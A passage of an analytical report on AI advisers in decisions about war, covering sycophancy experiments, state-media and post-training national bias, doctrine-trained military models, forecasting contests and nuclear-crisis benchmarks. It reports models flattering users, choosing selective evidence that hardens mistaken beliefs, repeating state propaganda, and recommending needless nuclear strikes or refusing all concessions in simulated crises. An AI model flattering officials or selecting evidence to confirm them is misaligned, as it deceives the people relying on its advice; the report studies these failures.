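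Warning users about flattery also helped, but only partly. Warned users soon spotted a chatbot that flattered nearly all the time, but they were still at some risk from one that flattered in 10% to 50% of its replies. They were worse at detecting flattery that relied on selected facts than flattery that relied on invented ones. This is a problem for governments, which may trust an adviser because its citations are accurate. A staff officer could confirm that every report cited in a case for war was genuine without learning which reports the AI had left out.

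Batista and Griffiths tested a similar mechanism on 557 real people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. Most people think of something like "increase by two", but the rule was simply that all three numbers were even. After each guess they received another example from GPT-5.1, which behaved in different ways for different groups:

| What the AI offered | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
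|---|---|---|
| Random examples of the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Examples chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Examples chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever the model did without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the model had about the same effect as one told to confirm the user's guess. Its examples could be valid and still mislead, because a sequence like 8, 10, 12 fits both the user's narrow guess and the real rule.

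Batista and Griffiths also proved that the evidence in such conversations is circular. If rational people name theories in proportion to how likely they think them, and a chatbot draws its evidence from the theory each person names, the evidence as a whole matches what the group already expected. The group's average belief does not change, but each person grows surer of the theory they named. If the ministers in a cabinet each consulted an AI privately, they could end up disagreeing more firmly without knowing any more about the enemy's strength.

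### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest. Most found that a more agreeable model leaves people firmer in their opinions than a less agreeable one. Their results differ on whether talking to the AI is better or worse than not talking to it, which some did not test.

| Experiment | Ordinary model | More agreeable model | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
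| Conlon and Schwardmann | Softened choices | No clear effect | Deciding alone |
| Rathje and colleagues | No clear effect | Hardened attitudes | A chat about pets |
| Cheng and colleagues | Not tested separately | Hardened judgements | A less agreeable model |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Improved factual beliefs | Same as the ordinary model | Web search; for the agreeable model, the ordinary one |
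| Batista and Griffiths | Raised confidence, few correct answers | Similar to the ordinary model | Random examples |

The Stanford experiments suggest that people would have judged their quarrels better with a less agreeable AI. They cannot show that people would have judged better without an AI, since everyone in them received AI advice. For a government that has already bought an AI adviser, comparing models may be more useful than comparing AI advice with none.

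What people knew beforehand probably matters more than whether they were making a choice or reporting a belief. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about gun control many times, so an ordinary chatbot has little to add, while few have thought hard about how to price a lottery ticket. In the number game, the only new information was the examples, and the model selected those to suit the guess. Someone might spend money more cautiously after a chat and still feel vindicated, but Conlon and Schwardmann also asked how sure people were that their first leaning was right, and the ordinary model did not clearly harden that belief either.

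The length of the conversation could matter even more. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants exchanged about nine messages with the AI per problem, and Batista and Griffiths' game lasted three rounds, while the simulated spirals built up over as many as 100. A planning staff might discuss one operation with the same system for months, which is closer to the simulation. But a real staff also hears from people who disagree. Longer conversations with real chatbots are hard to compare. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of 56 twenty-turn conversations with two versions of ChatGPT, found that the consumer app behaved very differently from the programming interface that researchers normally test. A military portal could differ from both.

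An agency choosing a model cannot tell from a benchmark score whether the model will harden or soften people's first opinions. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the ways researchers measure sycophancy and found that none directly tested how people perceive the answers. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary model would have scored badly on a count of supporting arguments, but people still made better decisions after using it.

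### Advice that contradicts the user

An adviser that corrects strategic myths has to change some minds by disagreeing, and an AI can do this. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello and colleagues, which found that dialogues with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. People tend to hold such beliefs firmly, so the finding gives some hope that an AI could also change a hawkish minister's mind. But the model in the study was set up to persuade, and a minister would have to permit a similar arrangement.

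Rathje's participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, and they consistently preferred the validating ones. The earlier example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the leader's adviser is honest, but the leader suspects that half the time it says no just to be contrary. A no should lower the leader's belief in a quick victory from 60% to 27%, but the suspicious leader would lower it only to 50%. If the same leader takes a yes at face value, the belief rises to 86%, a change of 26 points compared with 10 for a no.

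People may want only so much flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the extra-flattering model less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, though by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and were marginally less keen to use it again. The ordinary model was already fairly agreeable, so participants could still dislike being challenged. But the result suggests that officials would not necessarily ask for ever more praise.

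Representative examples are probably a better remedy than constant opposition. In the number game, about twice as many people found the true rule when they saw random examples of it as when they saw examples chosen to contradict their guess. A counterexample to "increase by two" shows players that this guess is wrong, but a random sample gives them a better idea of what else could be right. By analogy, a cabinet considering an air campaign might learn more from a representative set of past campaigns than from an AI told to argue against the plan.

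### Future officers and wrong advice

In all these experiments, people talk to an AI about their own opinions. Military staff will often instead receive a recommendation that they must accept or reject. They may trust the machine too much, which is called automation bias, or too little, which is called algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) attributes the 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655 to algorithm aversion. The combat system of the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

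Kahn and colleagues tested both errors on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had up to ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer, usually after receiving a right or wrong recommendation from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from nine countries who took the same test in 2022. These people were all aged 25 or under and had attended university.

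In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and familiarity with AI. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when testing was still under way, while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be the reason.

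The evidence for good calibration is weaker for the other error, rejecting correct AI advice. Kahn and colleagues counted this error about as often among cadets (44.4% of rounds) as among the public (45.1%). Even these figures may be misleading, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who kept that answer was not rejecting anything. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 44% of them. That makes roughly 520 rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516.

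Cadets also changed their answers less often in general. They had good reason to trust themselves, because they had done better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%). But someone who seldom changes an answer will avoid a lot of bad advice without being good at recognising it. This habit would be less reassuring in a leader, since Betts's presidents and generals were already confident in their first judgements.

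Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An AI that has been right about supplies, weather and enemy positions for a year may therefore get the least scrutiny when someone asks it how the enemy's government will respond to an invasion. Its record on the easier questions is weak evidence that it will be right about that one.

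### How far these people are from a head of government

None of these participants was deciding whether to go to war. Many were from online panels, and Batista and Griffiths paid theirs $1.10 for about five minutes. The cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1% of their marks for an introductory course. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could win or lose a few dollars, and few of them had reason to defend their first leaning afterwards. A head of government, by contrast, may already have announced the policy, promoted the people who support it and publicly threatened a foreign rival. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that flattery could have stronger effects where a person's identity or ego is involved.

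The net effect of these differences is unclear. Leaders have more at stake, which should make them think harder, and they have staff who can check an AI's claims. They already know more of the arguments, so they would learn less from a balanced chatbot. Flattery might affect them less because they are used to it, or more because few people around them will say that the AI is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow of people closer to military decisions. The American military respondents trusted AI in principle but took a conservative view of how the armed forces should use it. These surveys recorded attitudes, and an officer who favours caution in a questionnaire may act differently with an hour to decide.

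Business offers a rough parallel to a superior presenting a bad plan. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 on flawed instructions of the sort a manager might issue. Some models challenged the faulty assumptions and others went along with them, so a government's choice of supplier could matter a good deal. The experiment did not test how managers respond to the models. The paper also cites estimates that AI advice makes up 25% to 30% of a manager's final decision. If a cabinet gave an AI that much weight, the AI would have more influence on its decisions than many government departments.

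A head of government who reads only an aide's summary of an AI's answers cannot tell how often the AI disagreed. An aide who knows which way the leader leans may also write that view into the question, giving the AI something to agree with.

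## Do AI models repeat official national narratives?

An AI may favour some government's view even when an aide words a question neutrally. An official narrative can reach a model in three ways. Developers train models on public text, some of which governments write or censor. Developers can also add a national leaning during post-training, deliberately or by accident. Finally, a government can supply its own account by training a model on military doctrine or letting it search official files.

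A model may pick up another country's narrative from public text and post-training, which could be useful to a cabinet if that narrative contradicts its own. If a government supplies the model with its own doctrine and files, the model will mostly repeat what the government already believes.

### State media in the public text

The fullest evidence on public text comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), which reports six studies, most of them about China.

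The researchers first searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models, for documents that shared wording with news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, as many as 24% matched.

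Many of the matches probably come from ordinary websites. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says official phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like part of the general information environment. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted only pages from state and public media websites, which made up 0.2% of the Chinese text in a similar collection. The two teams used different methods, but reposting would help explain the gap between their results.

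These outlets' own pages make up a far larger share of the text in languages with little text online. They account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and more than half of those pages come from government-controlled outlets. In English, they account for less than 1% of pages. But government-controlled outlets' share of English-language state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, partly because independent broadcasters increasingly blocked the programs that collect web text.

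Censorship also removes material from the text, an effect that a search for propaganda would miss. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, points out that when a country forbids its media to criticise the government, a model has less criticism to learn from.

None of this proves that commercial models learned from state media, because their developers rarely disclose the training data. Waight and colleagues tested for this by giving several of these models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models supplied the rest 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they did for phrases from general web text.

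To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team then trained Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, further on state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. If the training had no effect, the figure would have been about 50%. State-scripted news also had more effect than other Chinese text. The change carried over into other languages, particularly those with similar writing systems. This experiment is the strongest causal evidence in the paper, though 6,400 documents at the end of training may have more influence than the same number scattered through trillions of words.

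Two further studies compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that one of them used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Nine human raters judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions and with questions about Russia and North Korea.

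The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Models described the government more favourably in the local language than in English where the press was less free, but language made little difference where the press was free. This is a correlation, and countries that censor their media differ from others in many ways, so the researchers examined the mechanism more closely in China.

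The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers have since repeated the main tests on current models, and the findings largely held. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom was strongly associated with a more pro-government leaning in the local language (a correlation of −0.89). Every current model they tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed state-media phrases much more often, although a model can memorise a slogan without endorsing it.

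When officials use an AI in their own language, its answers are therefore likely to be most favorable to governments that censor their press. Farrell and colleagues also expected these governments to have the fewest other ways of discovering their mistakes. The answers don't warn officials about the source of a claim, because models "separate the message from the messenger", as Stewart puts it. A foreign minister who would discount a claim in a newspaper editorial might trust it in an AI's summary.

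Some propagandists now seem to publish articles mainly to get them into AI training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes one such group, the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. An audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their responses. TildeOpen's developers filter Russian state propaganda out of their training text. Other developers could do the same, but someone has to decide what counts as propaganda, and few governments would apply that label to their own statements.

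### Post-training and the developer's country

Public text can't explain every difference between models. In the replication of the *Nature* studies, an AI judge compared nine current models within each language. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. Developers train their models on much of the same web text, so their own choices and any legal demands on them probably explain part of the difference.

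Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones, before and after post-training. Each model read short stories about two countries and chose A or B to indicate which country had acted more justifiably. In one story, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, and the two governments disagree about whether the pilot made a mistake. The researchers also reversed the order of the countries and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of choosing the first answer would not look like a national preference.

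Before post-training, most of the models were close to neutral about China. Afterwards, six of the seven had moved towards the side associated with their developer's country or region. All three Western models became less favourable to China. The results for the Chinese models, with English prompts, were more varied:

| Model | Chance of siding with China before post-training | After post-training |
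|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 46% | 95% |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | 44% | 54% |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | 19% | 48% |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | 38% | 33% |

These percentages are converted from the average log-odds scores that Bladon and Bent report. Only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. GLM moved a long way but finished near neutral. Its "before" version behaved so differently from the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already had some tuning.

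Seven models are too few to establish a rule. If post-training shifted each model toward or away from its developer's country at random, at least six of the seven would shift the same way one time in eight. A test that also considered the size of the shifts gave stronger evidence (p = 0.032), but Qwen's shift was much larger than the average. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), so that each would fit on one graphics card. A government would probably buy a much larger model, which may behave differently.

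Another problem is that forced choices reveal slight preferences that a model might never express in an ordinary answer. When Bladon and Bent asked Qwen to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, its final answers favoured China hardly more often than the other country, although the probabilities behind those answers still leaned towards China. A minister reading Qwen's replies might therefore have noticed little of the bias that the main test measured. On the other hand, the stories left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where a Chinese developer's preferences are likely to be strongest.

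Other tests don't always find that models favour their developer's country. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) compared four models' answers with the record of the UN Security Council. All four, including a newer version of Qwen, leaned towards the United States, Britain and France and against China and Russia. When the models were falsely told that a resolution had failed because of a veto and asked who had cast it, they mostly named Russia. That guess isn't clearly biased, since Russia has cast more vetoes than any other member. Still, the overall pattern suggests that Qwen's preference for China depends on the version and the question.

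### How far the two findings conflict

The *Nature* paper and *It's the Humans, Not the Data* report different measurements, so their findings don't necessarily conflict, despite the second paper's title. Waight and colleagues mainly compared how one model describes a government in two languages. Bladon and Bent compared which side a model takes in a dispute before and after post-training. A model could learn from its Chinese training text to describe the Chinese government favorably, and later learn from its developer to take a particular side in disputes.

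Bladon and Bent's figures fit this explanation. All seven models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English before post-training, when public text should have been the main influence, though the differences were mostly small. Some of the effect might have come from the translation, because an AI had translated the stories in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

Bladon and Bent also cannot tell whether post-training creates a preference or reveals an existing one. Before post-training, a model continues text and often answers questions badly, so a neutral score may only mean that the test failed to detect its leaning. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that models leaned the same way as their training text on eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration, even before post-training.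 In the one family of models with public data from both stages, the correlation between text and answers rose only from about 0.91 to 0.96 with post-training. The study covered English text and mostly domestic policy, so it is only indirect evidence about wars and borders.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed the same model family through four stages of training. They asked the models for arbitrary choices, such as a popular butterfly, then put the same questions in everyday settings. Preferences that stayed the same across settings rose only from 9.8% of questions at the first stage to 12.6% at the last, while those that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. If national preferences behaved the same way, those from post-training would be less stable. Qwen's leaning towards China may be an exception because it persisted across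 three wordings, but these were smaller changes than the ones Vo and colleagues made.

The *Nature* experiment is good evidence that public text can give a model a pro-government leaning, and the Qwen results are good evidence that post-training can greatly change a model's leaning. Neither paper shows which influence is larger in the models governments now use.

### Asking a model to be fair

A ministry worried about national bias might tell the model to avoid it. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tested this instruction on 109 historical events, such as the First Opium War and the Korean War. Four models read a neutral description of each event and two national accounts of it. They could choose either account, call both equally correct, or reject both.

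The researchers then added an instruction to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. In a separate test, they told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot. The table shows how often each model chose China's account in disputes between China and the United States:

| Model | No extra instruction | Told to be unbiased | Told to be a Chinese patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 19% | 17% | 95% |
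| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 24% | 21% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 21% | 17% | 93% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 14% | 14% | 100% |

Asking for fairness changed little. GPT-4o-mini preferred the American account 81% of the time before the instruction and 83% after it. Each percentage is based on only 14 events, which the researchers put to every model three times, so differences of a few points are not meaningful.

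Salnikov and colleagues also had no standard for judging which account was right. The American account may have been more accurate in some of these disputes, in which case a fair model should have kept choosing it. The patriot instruction explicitly called for China's perspective, so the models were complying. Still, the results suggest that a single line of instructions can create a national bias more easily than it can remove one. An agency could add such a line to an AI adviser's instructions without the cabinet seeing it.

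Bladon and Bent had more success with an instruction to be neutral, which cut Qwen's leaning towards China by 36% to 56%, depending on the question. A substantial leaning still remained. Neither instruction gave the model any new evidence about the dispute, which may be one reason they did not work better.

### A state's own doctrine and files

General-purpose models have little knowledge of how a particular army plans and fights, so armed forces have good reason to train their own. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) describes TRACLM, an early American attempt that used unclassified US Army doctrine. *SALUTE* (2026), from two South Korean universities, adds government documents, a decade of defence news and examples of preferred answers.

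Srivatsan argues that this kind of training can trap an armed force in its own assumptions, and calls this "algorithmic doctrinal reinforcement". Planners' assumptions shape both the system and the records it learns from, so its recommendations repeat those assumptions while appearing to support them independently. Commanders who accept the recommendations then emphasise whatever went well in their reports, such as the number of targets struck, and the system learns to recommend actions that produce more of those results.

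A strategic myth could survive in such a system for a long time. Suppose Admiral Tirpitz had trained a model on his navy's papers in 1910. Those papers would have contained many claims that Britain would not seriously contest a German fleet, and very little from the officers he had silenced. If asked about British intentions, the model would probably have repeated Tirpitz's view and cited the papers as support.

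Some developers directly reward models for agreeing with doctrine. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) describes a system that learned from senior officers' choices between pairs of strategic plans. The officers judged each plan partly on whether it followed doctrine, and the training reportedly raised doctrinal consistency from 84% to 91%. Doctrinal consistency is useful when a staff needs plans that its units can carry out, but the score would rise just as much if the doctrine were wrong.

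An agency can have a similar effect without training a model. In a method called retrieval, software finds documents relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model with the question. Li and colleagues tested this with questions about 251 disputed territories, using four older models and state media from the countries that claimed them. Giving the models one country's media moved their answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with the country's English-language media, which are mainly for foreigners.

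Giving the models media from every claimant made their answers more consistent across languages but tended to reduce their agreement with Wikipedia, the experiment's standard of accuracy. A defence ministry therefore could not rely on a rival's propaganda to balance its own files, and would also need sources written by people with no stake in the dispute.

These projects and experiments make the early steps of Srivatsan's argument plausible. The evidence that the whole process misled American commanders in the 2026 war with Iran is much thinner. Srivatsan cites four examples:

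- Targeting systems identified the school in Minab as military because they relied on satellite images taken nine years before the site, once a Revolutionary Guard complex, became a school.
- AI suggested about 42 targets an hour, too many for people to review properly.
- The systems did not expect Iran to close the Strait of Hormuz, because it had not acted that way before.
- Warnings about attacks on Gulf oil and gas facilities existed, but the software labelled them "low confidence".

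These claims rest on press reports and Srivatsan's own inferences. The only source for the last claim, which matters most to the argument, is a Cato Institute blog post. Srivatsan cites no briefing or record from inside the American command. Old photographs could also have misled a human analyst, and a high rate of targets shows that people were in a hurry but doesn't show that doctrine had shaped the list. The argument is best treated as a warning about how such systems could fail.

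### Favouring a country is different from believing a myth

Nearly all of this research measures whether a model favours a country or government. Snyder's strategic myths are instead claims about what will happen, such as that losing one outpost will set off a chain of further losses, or that victory will be easy. A model could side with China in every dispute and still correctly estimate that a particular invasion would fail. If a model with no national preference wrongly predicted that one loss would lead to many more, it would give the same bad advice in Washington and Beijing.

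In Bladon and Bent's tests with invented countries, Qwen favoured one called Zhaodong, whose name sounds Chinese, and disfavoured one called Bretherland. It could not have known anything about either country's army, allies or resources, so we can't infer from its preference how it would estimate the losses from a war.

Li and colleagues found Russian state media saying that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian state media said that Russia annexed it. Their sample contained about 216,000 English-language articles from the Russian side and 4,000 from the Ukrainian side. "Rejoined" suggests that the people of Crimea wanted to be part of Russia. A model that had learned this version might overestimate how many people in the next province would welcome Russian troops, and so underestimate the resistance.

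A direct test would be to ask models how often the loss of an outpost led to further losses, or how often threatened states joined the side that threatened them, and compare the answers with the historical record. Repeating the questions with different country names would help show whether wrong answers reflect the myth itself or bias towards particular countries. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

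The closest evidence comes from the simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which models brought up credibility, reputation and windows of opportunity without prompting, probably because these ideas are common in writing about strategy. Concern for reputation is related to the domino theory, and a closing window is a traditional argument for striking first. But both can be sensible considerations, and a model can mention them without exaggerating them. In the simulations, conflict sometimes came sooner when both sides' threats were highly credible, which contradicts one of Snyder's myths, that threats make rivals more cooperative.

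Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, found that the stated chance of success was the largest influence on 17 of 20 models' willingness to start a war. A myth of easy victory would inflate that number, which could make models more willing to start one. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain, so a model might also apply the same strategic idea differently depending on the country.

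General-purpose models may also resist these myths because they learn from text that includes a great deal of criticism of past expansion, such as histories of imperial Germany and Japan, memoirs and official inquiries about Vietnam and Iraq, and the work of scholars such as Snyder and Van Evera. A modern naval staff can ask a model how Tirpitz's plan turned out and get an answer in seconds, while his own staff had no such history to read.

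*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models only on Polish writing from before 1918, so they had no later text that could have contradicted the prejudices of the time. Given the period phrase "the Jewish question in Galicia", the models continued with antisemitic newspaper prose, and the larger one added invented population statistics. A neutral opening about news from Warsaw produced an ordinary birth notice. This evidence comes from tiny models and only a few samples.

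No one has measured how much the critical history in a modern model's training text reduces its belief in strategic myths. That history probably helps less in languages where censors have removed much of it, and even less after an armed force has trained the model to agree with its doctrine. A new dispute has no critical history yet, so a model can only compare it with earlier wars, and officials who want to fight will often say that the new dispute is different.

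## How well AI models judge questions of war and peace

A model with no national bias can still give bad advice about a war. To correct a minister, it has to estimate the results of a war better than the minister does and recommend force only when those estimates justify it. On short-term questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Their recommendations on force are less dependable, because they can change with the wording of the question or the goal in the instructions, and sometimes when someone repeats the same question.

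### Forecasting contests

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular Cup open to both people and machines. On 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes led the summer contest and AI agents held five of the top ten places, de Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In September AI systems finished first and second, and no AI had won the Cup before, according to the news agency AFP in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. That change of mind carries some weight, although de Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company.

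The winner of a single contest may have been lucky, so a comparison between teams is more informative. FutureEval, which Metaculus also runs, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

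Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The choice of bot also matters a great deal, because a team combining all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the professionals. A ministry that bought an average forecasting system would get much worse forecasts than the headline result suggests.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion using a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records, and few cabinets have one to consult. So a good AI adviser would probably improve on the forecasts that most governments get now on questions like those in the contests.

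### From short questions to the effects of conquest

Some strategic myths depend on claims that resemble the questions in forecasting contests. For example, whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz within a month of an attack is a precise question that can be answered soon after the attack. Other myths concern what happens over decades, such as the claim that a conquered province will prove worth the effort of taking it. Skill at the first kind of question may not carry over to the second.

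One problem is the lack of feedback on judgments about war. Typical questions in FutureEval's spring round asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Developers find out within months where their system went wrong on such questions. But if an adviser gave each of a series of military ventures a 20% chance of disaster when the true figure was 40%, it would take about 35 completed ventures to have a good chance of detecting the error. Historians would struggle to agree on 35 comparable modern conquests, whereas a forecasting contest can settle that many questions in a few weeks.

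Past wars are a poor test of a model's judgment if its training data includes how they ended. For example, if a model was trained on accounts of how the German naval race ended, its answers cannot show whether it would have predicted that result in 1900. Researchers could avoid this problem by training a model only on older text, but the existing models of this kind are tiny.

Nobody can check how the policy the cabinet rejected would have turned out, either, and people react to the policy it chooses. A forecast of Tesla's deliveries has little effect on them, but an invasion gives other states a reason to rearm and form alliances, perhaps under leaders who are not yet in office.

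Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian translation of an article from The Economist, asks whether prediction has limits that neither people nor AI can pass. The long-run effects of conquest may well be beyond any such limits. An adviser could still help by giving a wide range of possible outcomes. If a minister is certain that a conquest will pay for itself in twenty years, the adviser can correct that certainty by saying that nobody can know.

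### Models as advisers

There is no agreed list of right answers on when to use force, so tests of AI models' judgment can show what the models tend to recommend and how stable those recommendations are, but not whether following them would have turned out well.

CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* summarises a 2025 benchmark that tested models of the ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama generation on 400 scenarios. Some widely used models recommended escalation in a crisis markedly more often than others, but all of them strongly preferred cooperation in international relations in general. CSIS treats both tendencies as biases. It considers the preference for cooperation a bias because states now often hedge or use coercive diplomacy. But that preference might also be good advice, and the benchmark cannot show whether it is.

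A newer test focuses on nuclear policy. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

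Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers to these scenarios, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Snyder argues that misplaced faith in threats helps produce overexpansion, so an adviser that readily suggests them could do harm even if it almost never suggests an attack. It is unclear whether these threats were unwise, because Jensen and colleagues have no expert answers to compare them with. They do cite a 2024 wargame of a US-China conflict in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

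The answers were also unstable. The researchers asked each model every question five times, changing the order of the options each time. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others.

This instability lets officials easily get the advice they want without altering the model or lying about what it wrote. If a model recommends a nuclear threat on 20% of attempts, an aide who asks five times has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting that recommendation at least once. The aide can then show the minister only that answer.

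Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the situation endangered the state's existence and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. Coalitions that favour expansion usually justify it as a matter of survival, so it is encouraging that the added sentences had no significant effect on most of the models.

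A model can be restrained in a crisis but less so on other questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates this. When the researchers let the models reject all the listed options on a sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, each time proposing cooperation with conditions attached.

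Advisers became far more aggressive in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which told nine models that their leadership expected them to win. Each model advised a fictional nuclear power in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. In one version, the model's side was so far ahead that it would win without a nuclear strike. With English prompts, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max still recommended launching in all 30 runs, and Gemini Flash 3 did so in 79%. Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

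GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 advised a state in both experiments. They recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers in one experiment and in every run of the needless-strike test in the other. Giving a model the role of adviser therefore does not guarantee restraint. The difference probably comes from the game setting and the goal, since launching removed all risk of losing and carried no penalty in the game. A staff that asks an AI how to win a war may get an equally narrow answer, even if the same AI would have advised against the war if asked whether to fight it.

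### Models as leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, both sides secretly chose an action from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of the options involved some concession, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns, though a losing side sometimes reduced the violence. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the crises.

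GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when the crisis had no time limit, mostly because it held back while its opponents advanced. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in all eight. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, "now or never" is a common argument for expansion, and a model that seemed cautious in a test without a deadline could respond badly to it.

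The models also reasoned in ways that resemble Snyder's myths. In one game, Claude wrote that accepting an opponent's gains would "trigger cascade effects globally", which is the domino theory. Claude may not have invented the idea, because in some scenarios backing down would lead to further defections. In another game, Claude had almost won with one turn left. Because GPT-5.2 had failed to carry out a nuclear threat, Claude concluded that its opponent's resolve might be weakening and treated it as a paper tiger. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won.

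Across all the games, however, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear signal, threat or strike. A cabinet could therefore learn more from the results of many simulated crises than from the reasoning of any single player in them. It would still need to check the simulation against real crises, because the game's rules rewarded victory and its leaders had fixed personalities, including one who was fond of taking risks.

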